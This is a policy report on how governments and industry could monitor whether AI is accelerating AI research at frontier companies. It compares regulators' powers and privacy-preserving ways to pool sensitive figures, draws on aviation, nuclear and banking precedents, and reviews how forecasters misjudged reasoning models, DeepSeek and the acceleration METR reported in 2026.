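Congress has stronger tools, because refusing its subpoena can lead to prosecution for contempt. Mowshowitz, crediting the journalist Kelsey Piper, has urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic. Members would then see the basis for METR's estimate that AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and could ask CAISI to check it. But a subpoena for one document would cover only one company in October 2026, and members would have nothing to compare it to. Giving Congress secrets can also be risky, because the Constitution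 protects members from being sued or prosecuted for revealing them in debate.

### Compelled documents and testimony

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already used its legal powers to demand information from AI companies. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and it reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, 2026, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies reportedly received similar demands (Axios, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

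The FTC can compel companies to provide information that they may stop disclosing voluntarily when it matters most. Its investigators can also compare executives' testimony with company documents. But these demands rest on the FTC's power to examine unfair or deceptive practices. It would have a case if a company had told the public that AI barely affected its research while its records showed the opposite. It would have little to pursue against a company that had automated its research rapidly but said nothing publicly about it.

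Another FTC power, Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, fits monitoring better because it lets the agency order companies to file special reports about their business even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. The FTC used this power in January 2024 to question five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, about investments and partnerships in AI. It could order the same companies to report how they divide their compute and how much of their research is done by AI. The order would have to relate to the FTC's work on competition or consumer protection, and companies might challenge it. But Section 6(b) is the closest existing American law comes to the reporting duty that several groups want Congress to create.

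### Choosing between them

| Body | Can it compel evidence? | What it can see of internal AI use | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | No | What companies agree to show, including some internal safeguards | British ministers, and through them Parliament |
| CAISI | No | What companies agree to show | The Commerce Secretary |
| Super Intelligence Force | Only through existing agencies' powers | Possibly intelligence on foreign developers | The president |
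| EU AI Office | Yes, for models the AI Act covers | Records relevant to compliance | The European Commission |
| International network | No | What its members can share | Its member governments |
| FTC | Yes, within its remit | Company documents and sworn testimony | Its commissioners, with oversight from Congress |
| US congressional committee | Yes, if the majority agrees | Whatever it subpoenas | Congress and voters |

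Expertise matters most in measurement. METR's evidence had several plausible interpretations, and officials who couldn't examine the choice of benchmarks or baseline would have to accept the company's interpretation. Technical institutes have the advantage in examining such choices. Legislators mostly rely on outside experts. In September, for example, METR's president gave a Senate subcommittee written testimony on AI agent incidents.

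Institutes can also act quickly. Burnham announced principles for AI policy the day after AISI's directors wrote their letter, while the FTC began its investigation in the summer and was still demanding testimony in late October. When a company's models improve as fast as Anthropic's, the evidence can go out of date in a few months.

Security agencies are best equipped to protect sensitive files, but they may also withhold harmless information from the public. The unpublished American framework illustrates this risk. They may also want to use the most capable models themselves, which gives them a reason to favour faster progress.

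No government body is fully independent of the industry. In September 2026 the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funder, while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic, and called this a clear conflict of interest (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Legislatures are useful because they can question the monitors as well as the companies, although this can be slow. The Commons business committee complained the same month that AISI had gone almost two months without confirming a meeting the committee had requested.

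The best arrangement would divide the work among three bodies. A regulator would order companies to supply the same figures every quarter and penalise those that didn't. A technical institute would check the figures and publish findings about the industry as a whole. A legislative committee would receive a confidential version and could ask why officials had or hadn't acted.

Keeping the institute separate from the regulator would cause some delay, but companies may be more candid with researchers who can't fine them. The EU AI Office combines the two roles, so it should be quicker to follow up a suspicious figure with a formal demand, but companies may tell it less informally. Britain has the institute and the committee but no regulator with power over frontier models. The United States has bodies that could fill all three roles, and the FTC could try ordering companies to provide the first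 set of figures without waiting for a new law.

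## Sharing sensitive data without publishing it

A regulator that collected the same figures from every company would have to decide who else could see them. It could publish them, keep them confidential, or choose something in between. For example, companies can give their figures to someone who releases only a total, or they can calculate the total together without showing anyone their own numbers.

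### Why the most useful data are hard to share

The figures that best show whether research is speeding up are also the most informative to competitors. Chan and colleagues point out that a company's use of compute reveals both how much it has and how productive its research is. Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence for a similar reason.

News that a company's research had doubled in pace could also move share prices, including those of its chip suppliers, so whoever holds the data would need rules to stop staff from trading on it. A file covering every leading company would be more useful to a spy than any one company's records.

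Competition law is a less obvious problem, because companies that know each other's plans may find it easier to stop competing, even without a formal agreement. If three developers learned every month that none of them was speeding up, each could safely ease its own efforts. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covers a September lawsuit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers.

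In *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, Yildirim (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government that month to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But they were asked about companies jointly slowing the release of new capabilities. Pooling old statistics should be much easier to defend, especially if the companies never see each other's figures. The companies could also ask the Justice Department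 for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a planned arrangement.

### Who could hold the data

| Holder | Who sees a company's own figures | Who could force disclosure | If someone hacks the holder | If the holder loses its independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company, with inspection rights for outsiders | Its staff, and inspectors who visit | Courts, regulators and legislatures | One company's data leaks | The company shows inspectors a flattering selection |
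| An assessor bound by contract | The assessor's team | Courts and legislatures, whatever the contract says | The data of each company it assesses leaks | It softens its findings to keep its access |
| An industry body | Its staff, and other members if the rules are weak | Courts, including in competition lawsuits against members | Every member's data leaks | Large members write rules that suit them |
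| An independent intermediary | Its staff | Courts, unless a law protects the data | Every participant's data leaks | Whoever funds it decides what it studies |
| A government office | Officials with permission | Courts, legislatures and, without an exemption, anyone who files a public records request | Every company's data leaks | Officials favour some companies and threaten others |

Detailed records, such as logs of what research agents did, are safest with the company, because there is no second copy to steal. But inspectors then need a way to check that nobody has altered them. The company could send a regulator a hash of its records every month. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. The regulator learns nothing about the records from the code, but an inspector can later recalculate it to check whether they have changed.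 This doesn't show whether the records were accurate in the first place.

A contract suits a single study and lets the company sue an assessor who leaks, but it gives the public no right to a second study. An industry body can compare its members, though it usually depends on them for money and can't easily punish one that leaves. An independent intermediary has less reason to protect any one company if several parties fund it.

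Normally, only a government office can penalise a company for refusing to report. It is therefore the best place for companies to send a short quarterly report, even though officials could misuse what they learn. A hack would do limited damage if the office held only a page of figures from each company and the companies kept the underlying records.

### What a total gives away

Suppose three companies report how much compute they use to run AI internally. The figures are 60, 30 and 10, and an intermediary publishes only the total of 100.

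The company with 30 subtracts its own figure from the total and learns that the other two hold 70. It doesn't know how that is split, but the leader can't have more than 70, which is only 17% above the true figure. If satellite images suggest that the smallest company has between 5 and 15, the leader must have between 55 and 65. If the largest and smallest companies shared their figures with each other, they could calculate the middle one's exactly.

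Each new release adds information. If the total rises to 120 next quarter while the middle company stays at 30, that company learns that the others' combined figure has grown from 70 to 90. If a fourth company joins and nothing else changes, the total rises by exactly the newcomer's figure. An intermediary could make a newcomer's figure harder to work out by admitting new companies in groups.

Adding companies helps only if they are large enough. With five more companies of 10 each, the total would be 150, and the middle company would learn only that its seven rivals together hold 120, twice the leader's 60. With five more companies of 1 each, it would learn that its rivals hold 75, which still reveals a lot about the leader.

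There are too few large AI developers for combined figures to conceal each company's data. Guidelines that US agencies issued for health care in 1996, and that other industries also used, provide a useful test. They generally protected exchanges of price and cost data if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure drew on at least five companies, none of which accounted for more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in 2023. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used by five leading developers would fail the 25% test, because OpenAI has about 28% of the total and Google DeepMind about 26%.

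### Ranges and growth rates

The intermediary could publish a range instead of an exact total. If it said that the three companies used between 75 and 125 units, the middle company would learn only that the other two together used between 45 and 95. But a rise from 100 to 120 in a quarter would stay within the range, so the public wouldn't see the 20% growth.

A growth rate is often better to publish than the total. If the intermediary announced only that the total had risen by 20%, the middle company could not subtract its own figure to find its rivals' combined figure. It could still tell whether its rivals as a group were growing faster than it was, and could learn more with a good outside estimate of their size. But the public would get the figure that matters most for detecting an acceleration. Medians are a bad choice for such a small group, since the median of 60, 30 and 10 is the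 middle company's exact figure.

Companies can also give vaguer descriptions. Chan and colleagues think a company would find it less sensitive to say that AI can't change production code on its own than to publish its full list of permissions. They also expect companies to be less reluctant to share gains in compute efficiency if these are reported as a single figure for the industry.

Any industry-wide figure can hide the company that a monitor most needs to notice. Suppose the smallest company triples its internal use from 10 units to 30, the largest cuts its use from 60 to 50, and the others stay at a combined 30. The total rises by only 10%. Totals can inform the public about the industry, but someone with the power to act still has to see each company's figures.

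### Delays and secure rooms

Most research secrets lose value with time. A competitor gains little from learning how a company divided its compute a year ago if both companies have since changed their methods. But publishing the figures late makes them less useful as a warning, especially when progress is speeding up. The regulator should therefore get current figures, and the public should get them later. Fixing the publication date in advance would stop a company from holding back bad news.

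Some questions need detailed records, and a secure room lets outsiders study them without taking them away. National statistics offices have long given researchers access to confidential data in a similar way. For an AI company, it could work like this:

1. The company copies the agreed records to a computer with no internet connection.
2. An outside analyst works on that computer, without a phone or other personal devices.
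3. The analyst asks to take out a result, such as the share of experiments that AI designed.
4. A checker compares the request with rules agreed beforehand and releases the result if it reveals nothing else.

The checker should not work for the company, which could otherwise block embarrassing results by calling them sensitive. The company also chooses which records to copy, so the analyst needs a way to test whether they are complete, such as comparing the chip-hours in the records with the company's electricity and cloud bills.

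### Adding up numbers that nobody sees

Companies can also calculate a total without trusting anyone with their figures. The simplest method, called additive secret sharing, splits each figure into random pieces.

Call the three companies A, B and C. Each one splits its figure into three pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. It picks two pieces at random and chooses the third so that the last three digits of their sum match its real figure:

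| | Piece for A | Piece for B | Piece for C | Sum of pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A splits 60 | 412 | 873 | 775 | 2,**060** |
| B splits 30 | 205 | 318 | 507 | 1,**030** |
| C splits 10 | 690 | 144 | 176 | 1,**010** |
| Sum of pieces received | 1,**307** | 1,**335** | 1,**458** | |

Each company adds up its column and announces the last three digits, which are 307, 335 and 458. These add up to 1,100, and the last three digits, 100, are the correct total. The method works for any total below 1,000, and larger totals only need more digits. B has received the number 873 from A, but because A chose it at random, B can't tell from it whether A's figure is 60 or 600.

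More elaborate versions can calculate a growth rate, or check whether any company has crossed a threshold, and reveal only the answer. Employers in Boston have used this kind of calculation to measure pay gaps without showing each other their payrolls.

The method protects the inputs to the calculation, but not what people can infer from the result. B can still subtract 30 from 100 and learn that the others together hold 70. A yes-or-no answer can also reveal a lot. If the answer is that someone has crossed the threshold, and B knows it hasn't, B knows that A or C has.

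The method also does not stop a company from lying. B could enter 15 instead of 30, and nobody would see the false figure. Honest mistakes, such as entering thousands instead of millions, are harder to catch too. The calculation could reject implausible figures, but an auditor would still have to check each company's number against its records before it went in. Secret sharing can replace the trusted intermediary but not the auditor. With only three to five large companies, all of which would need auditing anyway, secret sharing may not be worth the trouble unless they refuse to trust any intermediary.

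### How US airlines pool safety data

The best-documented precedent is Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the airline industry started in 2007. Airlines contribute flight recordings and safety reports from staff. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, is the trusted third party. It removes details that could identify a flight or crew, and a board of officials and industry representatives approves each study (FAA, 2020). The rules forbid using the data to punish anyone. An airline can compare its own operations with a pooled average without seeing any other airline's figures.

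The FAA, airlines and pilot unions were slow to build trust and had spent about ten years working out legal protections for sharing safety data, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. In an early version of ASIAS, the data stayed on separate private servers, and analysts ran queries across them. HSToday reported that by September 2020 the system included 41 airlines, which the FAA said accounted for 99% of air carrier operations.

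The effect of pooling data on flight safety is harder to determine. US airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash, but aircraft and training also improved. In the FAA's report, the industry co-chair of its safety team said the team had for the first time approved measures against a risk that had not already caused a fatal accident. That statement is better evidence than the crash record that pooling gave an early warning, though it comes from someone who helped run the programme.

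Confidentiality also made the data less useful to the regulator. The DOT Office of Inspector General's 2013 audit, *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress*, found that inspectors had limited access. Most inspectors and analysts did not use the system, and the FAA was still "years away" from using it to predict problems, according to The Washington Times (2013).

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* found that safety data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes there, but that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not analyse the data enough or act in time. The Army had no programme to monitor its helicopters'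 flight data, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*. A year later, the head of the NTSB was still urging the FAA to write a simple definition of a close call.

AI companies could copy several features of ASIAS, including a neutral host, rules agreed before any data moves, and comparisons with a pooled average. They would also need data from everyone who could cause an accident, a shared definition of the warning sign, and someone with a duty to act on it, all of which were missing in Washington.

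Removing names would work less well for AI than for aviation, because it is much easier to guess which of five developers has the most compute than to trace one flight among millions. AI companies also have more to lose by sharing, since they compete on how fast their research moves, while airlines lose little when a rival flies more safely. Banning punishment based on shared data would be a mistake if the regulator received no other data, so voluntary sharing should supplement compulsory reports rather than replace them.

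### Nuclear plants and banks

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff on loan from other plants, inspect and rate each plant. The public doesn't see the ratings, but the heads of the other companies do, so a poor rating hurts a company's reputation among its peers. The industry's insurer also takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.

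American nuclear plants ran at under 60% of capacity on average in 1980 and at about 90% by the early 2000s, partly because they had fewer unplanned shutdowns. INPO probably deserves some credit, but government regulation and new owners also contributed. INPO's peer reviews have also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, which INPO and government inspectors had both missed.

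AI companies could use mixed review teams and give the results to insurers or boards. But most nuclear companies in 1979 sold power in separate regions, so a reviewer from another plant usually wasn't a competitor. An OpenAI researcher who reviewed Anthropic's automated research would learn things that OpenAI could use immediately. Recently retired staff or government experts would be safer reviewers. Nuclear companies also knew that another accident anywhere could shut all of them down. AI companies would have a similar reason to watch each other only if they expected one company's accident to bring restrictions on all of them.

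Banks share warnings about cyberattacks through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, founded in 1999. They can submit a warning anonymously, and a colour label shows how widely recipients may pass it on. When attackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic in 2012 and 2013, the banks hit early gave others technical details that helped them prepare. Evidence that this sharing works comes mostly from participants' accounts like this one, since nobody can count the attacks that failed because of a warning.

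A 2015 law protected companies that shared information about cyber threats from some lawsuits, including antitrust suits. It lapsed in October 2025 and Congress revived it the following month, so companies can't assume such protection is permanent.

The colour labels and the legal protection could both work for AI. But banks face the same attackers, and a bank that describes an attack loses almost nothing to its competitors. AI companies are in a similar position when they warn each other about hackers, but not when they reveal how much of their research they have automated.

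### What AI companies already exchange

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, resembles the banks' system more than the airlines'. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as of May 2026 as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI and the leading Chinese developers were not among them.

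The agreement covers weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate them, and "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons. Recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security purposes, such as designing tests or improving safeguards. Members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, details of security flaws and better safety procedures, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum says this has led to concrete improvements but gives no figures. The full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether a member that shares nothing faces any consequence.

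One of the capabilities of concern is model autonomy, so a company could warn the others that a new model can do research on its own. But the published categories don't include how much research AI does or how fast it is moving. Adding those figures would be risky under the current design, because members would be giving them directly to competitors. To avoid that, the Forum would have to collect the figures itself and return only pooled results. The problem of the 60, 30 and 10 would then apply to a group of six.

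AI companies' agreements with government institutes mostly cover access to models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before and after release. Google DeepMind's December 2025 agreement with Britain's AISI also provides for sharing data and ideas in joint safety research. None of these agreements is known to include regular figures on automated research.

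A planned industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, could go further. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch it by early 2027, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). A pool of research data would need standard definitions and certified auditors.

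The companies based the plan on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. But most brokers that deal with the public must by law join FINRA, and a government agency oversees it. The new authority would start without government oversight, and the companies have not set out how it would enforce its rules. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that they had wanted federal involvement, but a draft executive order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia opposed it. It adds that Meta would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations. A pool without Meta would leave out about a sixth of the compute in Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers, and the remaining developers' figures would be easier to work out.

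The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less with each other if sharing triggers a duty to report to a regulator. That is a good reason to keep the two channels separate, but separation would also let a company warn five competitors, but not the government, about a model that does its own research.

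## How the monitors did when AI surprised them

Better data from companies would help monitors only if a lack of data misled them before. A monitor can miss a change for four reasons: the data did not exist, a company kept them secret, they were public but few people read them, or people read them and drew the wrong conclusion. Reporting laws mainly help with secrecy and do little when public documents go unread.

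Three surprises provide a rough test of the monitors: reasoning models in late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap models soon afterwards, and the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in 2026. People often remember having expected a surprise, so what they wrote beforehand is better evidence of their expectations than what they said later.

### Reasoning models

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning. On December 20 it announced o3, which scored far higher on two tests that earlier models had mostly failed.

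FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Earlier models had solved at most about 2% of them, and OpenAI said that o3 solved 25%. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy. Its creator, François Chollet, said that OpenAI's models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5% (quoted in Willison 2024). The o1 preview reached about 20%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that o3 scored 75.7% within the competition's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute.

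Prominent observers had expected much slower progress. When the ARC Prize competition opened in June 2024, its organisers wrote that progress towards general AI had stalled. In November the mathematician Terence Tao, who had seen some of the hardest FrontierMath problems, expected that AI would not be able to solve them for at least several years. The o3 result did not quite prove Tao wrong, because about a quarter of the problems were closer to olympiad level and o3 may have solved mainly those.

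| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Epoch AI describes ways to trade compute spent on training for compute spent on answering |
| June 2024 | The ARC Prize organisers write that progress has stalled |
| September 12, 2024 | OpenAI previews o1 and shows its scores rising with thinking time |
| November 2024 | Epoch AI releases FrontierMath, and the press reports smaller gains from larger training runs |
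| December 20, 2024 | OpenAI announces o3 |
| March 2025 | METR's first time-horizon paper suggests that progress sped up in 2024 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI releases a different version of o3, with lower scores |

The best clue was a chart in OpenAI's o1 announcement, which showed accuracy on a mathematics competition rising steadily each time the model used several times more compute per answer. Anyone could have extrapolated the trend, but much of the discussion in November was about whether larger training runs had stopped improving models. Reports that they had may well have been accurate, but they were a poor guide to overall progress because OpenAI had found another way to improve its models.

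Readers who took the o3 scores at face value made the opposite mistake. Willison's *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* noted that the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 puzzles, or about $17 each. At the same price per unit of compute, the more expensive setting would have cost about $2,900 a puzzle. Customers never got the system that produced the December scores. ARC Prize found that the version OpenAI released in April scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at its medium setting, and Epoch AI measured only about 10% on FrontierMath. The jump was still real, since 53% was about ten times the score of OpenAI's best model a year earlier.

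Chollet had judged the limits of o3 well. Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* reported his prediction that o3 might score under 30% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The released version scored no more than 3%. The same article says that combinations of other programs had already passed 81% on ARC-AGI-1. That test was therefore much closer to saturation than a single OpenAI model's score of 5% suggested.

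### Indices that counted only training

An index of training compute could not register most of this. o3 scored almost 12 percentage points higher on ARC-AGI-1 when it used 172 times as much compute per answer, with no change in its training compute. Epoch AI had explained in 2023 why that could happen, but its main compute series continued to count training runs. Lawmakers were also slow to adjust. California's SB 53, which the governor signed a year after o1 appeared, does not count the compute a model uses to answer toward its threshold.

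Extra thinking time raises a model's test scores, so an index built from those scores reflects it indirectly. But Epoch AI did not launch its Capabilities Index until 2025, so nobody could use it to see the trend change in 2024 as it happened. Epoch AI has since tested for acceleration using four arrangements of the data. One fills in the scores between record-setting releases, so that companies don't appear to progress faster merely because they release models more often.

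METR was quicker, publishing a paper three months after the o3 announcement. The International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 governments support, has a slower schedule and was behind before it was published. The text was final on December 5, 2024, and the chair had to add a note about o3 before the report came out on January 29, 2025.

### The row over FrontierMath's funding

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a test that was supposed to be an independent check on the companies, and Epoch AI did not disclose this when it released the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI's role became public only when the company announced its record score. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a complaint posted in January 2025, said that contributors had not known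 who was paying and that most of them had believed the answers would stay fully private.

*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of Epoch AI's agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned set of 50 whose solutions it would not receive. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI had paid for them. Epoch AI asked for that permission before the benchmark's November release and got an answer only shortly before the o3 announcement.

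There is no public evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch AI not to. But Epoch AI was still finalising the set of 50 in January, so it could not have used that set to check o3's record score in December, and readers had to trust OpenAI.

Epoch AI was responsible for some of the secrecy. Its contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and it admitted that it should have done so more systematically. It promised that in future it would disclose sponsors and data access from the start. Its donations page now lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including about $48 million from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving since June 2022. Foundation money avoids the conflict that OpenAI's money created, but relying so heavily on one donor is another weakness.

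### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, released a model called V3 on December 26, 2024. On January 20 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion. Investors feared that AI companies would need far fewer chips if good models were so cheap to train.

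| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek publishes V2, with design changes that cut the cost of training and running it |
| November 2024 | Epoch AI estimates how far open models trail closed ones, and DeepSeek previews a reasoning model |
| December 26, 2024 | DeepSeek publishes V3 and a technical report that gives the training cost |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 for anyone to download |
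| January 27, 2025 | Nvidia's shares fall, and President Trump calls DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry |
| January 30, 2025 | Italy's data protection authority orders a block on the DeepSeek app |
| September 30, 2025 | CAISI publishes its evaluation of DeepSeek's models |

The cost figure had been public for a month before the crash. The new developments in late January were R1's scores, which were about as good as o1's on several tests, and a free app that let millions of people try the model.

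Many people also misunderstood the figure. DeepSeek had multiplied the chip time for V3's training by an assumed rental price:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

That covers one successful training run. DeepSeek's technical report states that it leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, the price of buying the chips and the additional training that turned V3 into R1. If the final run took between 9.6% and 22.6% of DeepSeek's research compute, the range of Epoch AI's estimates for three other developers, that compute would have cost about $25 million to $58 million in all. (This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek has not published the share.)

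The efficiency gain was also less surprising than it looked. For each word fragment, V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments. The usual formula gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI estimates that training the original GPT-4, released 21 months before V3, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, 6.4 times as many as V3. At the yearly rate Ho and colleagues had estimated in March 2024, efficiency would improve about sixfold in 21 months, with a range of roughly 3 to 18. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so the true gain was larger than 6.4-fold, but it could easily have been within that range.

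V3 looked much more extraordinary when compared with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had come out only five months earlier and used more than 11 times as much compute. The trend predicted an efficiency gain of about 1.5-fold in that time. But much of the apparent leap came from Llama's inefficient design, which used all the model's parameters for every word fragment. Other developers had already moved away from that design.

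Monitors were less accurate about how far China lagged behind the US. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, who had chaired a US national commission on AI, put the American lead at two or three years. Epoch AI came closer in November, estimating that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched GPT-4o after seven months. Its reasoning model, R1, caught up with the o1 preview in about four months and with the full o1 in under two, both shorter than the low end of Epoch's range. But Epoch's estimate covered open models from any country, and nearly all the evidence behind it predated reasoning models.

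Officials reacted much faster to the app than to the models. Within about a week of the crash, Italy acted against the app over privacy and Australia banned it from government devices. CAISI took eight months to publish an evaluation, which found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. Independent testers were faster than CAISI. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers June to August, lists DeepSeek's models among those METR had recently evaluated.

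### What forecasters expected in 2026

The third surprise was the speed of research itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from METR's November assessment, that AI alone had made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%.

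Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had given a more detailed estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), which describes the start of April. He estimated that AI was making engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected a figure between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. If the true figure was 1.7, AI's contribution was two to five times as large as he forecast.

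The forecast may have been closer than it seemed. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration as low as 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that increase, its contribution would be 1.24, within Greenblatt's range. The April estimate could also have been right for April, since METR counted work done with stronger models over the following months.

Greenblatt's assumptions, set out that month on the Redwood Research blog, show where an error could have come from. They count two-thirds of progress as better methods and one-third as more training compute:

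speed-up = ⅔ × (labour uplift)^0.55 + ⅓

The formula gives a speed-up of 1.18 for a labour uplift of 1.55, Greenblatt's best guess. It would give METR's speed-up of 1.7 if the uplift were about 3.7, which is close to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff had reported in March and that Greenblatt thought very unlikely. Greenblatt had complained at the time that almost nothing about the staff survey was public, and had said that a credible fourfold uplift would shorten the expected wait for fully automated coding from four years to 1.3.

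Forecasters who relied on public results had reasons to expect slower progress. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They raised that figure to 75% in July. In November, their group estimated that AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic was five months ahead of the same scenario. The earlier and later estimates could both be right, because the earlier ones averaged many kinds of prediction, while the later one covers research at a single company.

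| Date | What someone had written |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | METR notes that AI abilities may be advancing faster than the long-term trend |
| August 2025 | ryan_greenblatt judges that the year's progress was only somewhat faster than before |
| February 2026 | Lifland and Kokotajlo put progress at 65% of their scenario's pace |
| April 2026 | *My picture of the present in AI* puts the speed-up from AI at 1.15 or 1.2 |
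| May 2026 | METR warns that Anthropic's risk argument overlooks acceleration before full automation |
| By late July 2026 | METR publishes a note arguing that Anthropic's labour uplift is plausibly above two |
| August 2026 | The AI Futures Project's models give under 4% to a speed-up of 1.7 by November |
| Late September 2026 | Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 estimates an acceleration of at least 1.5 |
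| November 5, 2026 | METR publishes its assessment |

### What they said they had missed

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) admitted that AI was already much better at AI research, and improving faster, than Davidson had realised. Davidson had also underestimated how much extra research labour a moderate rise in capability would bring. In a more careful revision published six days later, Davidson took METR's findings "at face value" and left open whether the speed-up came from coding, better research ability or something else.

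Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in their model's settings and structure but reached no firm conclusion. They still moved their forecasts much earlier. Before the assessment, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected faster progress than the others in the group, had given a 50% chance that AI would outperform the best human AI researchers before 2029. Afterwards, all the group's forecasters thought this would probably happen in 2027.

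Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, and pointed to Anthropic's own estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks earlier. His criticism is fair to people who had not read the estimate, but less fair to those who had reasons to discount the company's figures. When Anthropic reported in November 2025 that its heaviest AI users typically felt twice as productive, one participant in a LessWrong forum discussion started by wunan didn't believe it, because developers in METR's trial of early-2025 tools had overestimated how much AI helped them. But that trial could not show how much newer tools helped.

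Forecasters also tended to overcorrect. In 2025 Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that AI agents might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August. The agents fell well short, and Greenblatt's later estimates were too low if METR's central figure is right. Cotra overcorrected upward. In January 2026 Cotra's middle range for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 15 to 40 hours. In March, after a model reached about 12 hours, Cotra guessed over 100. In November METR measured GPT-6 Astra at about a work week on its new tasks, near the top of the January range and far below the March guess. The change of tasks makes this comparison rough.

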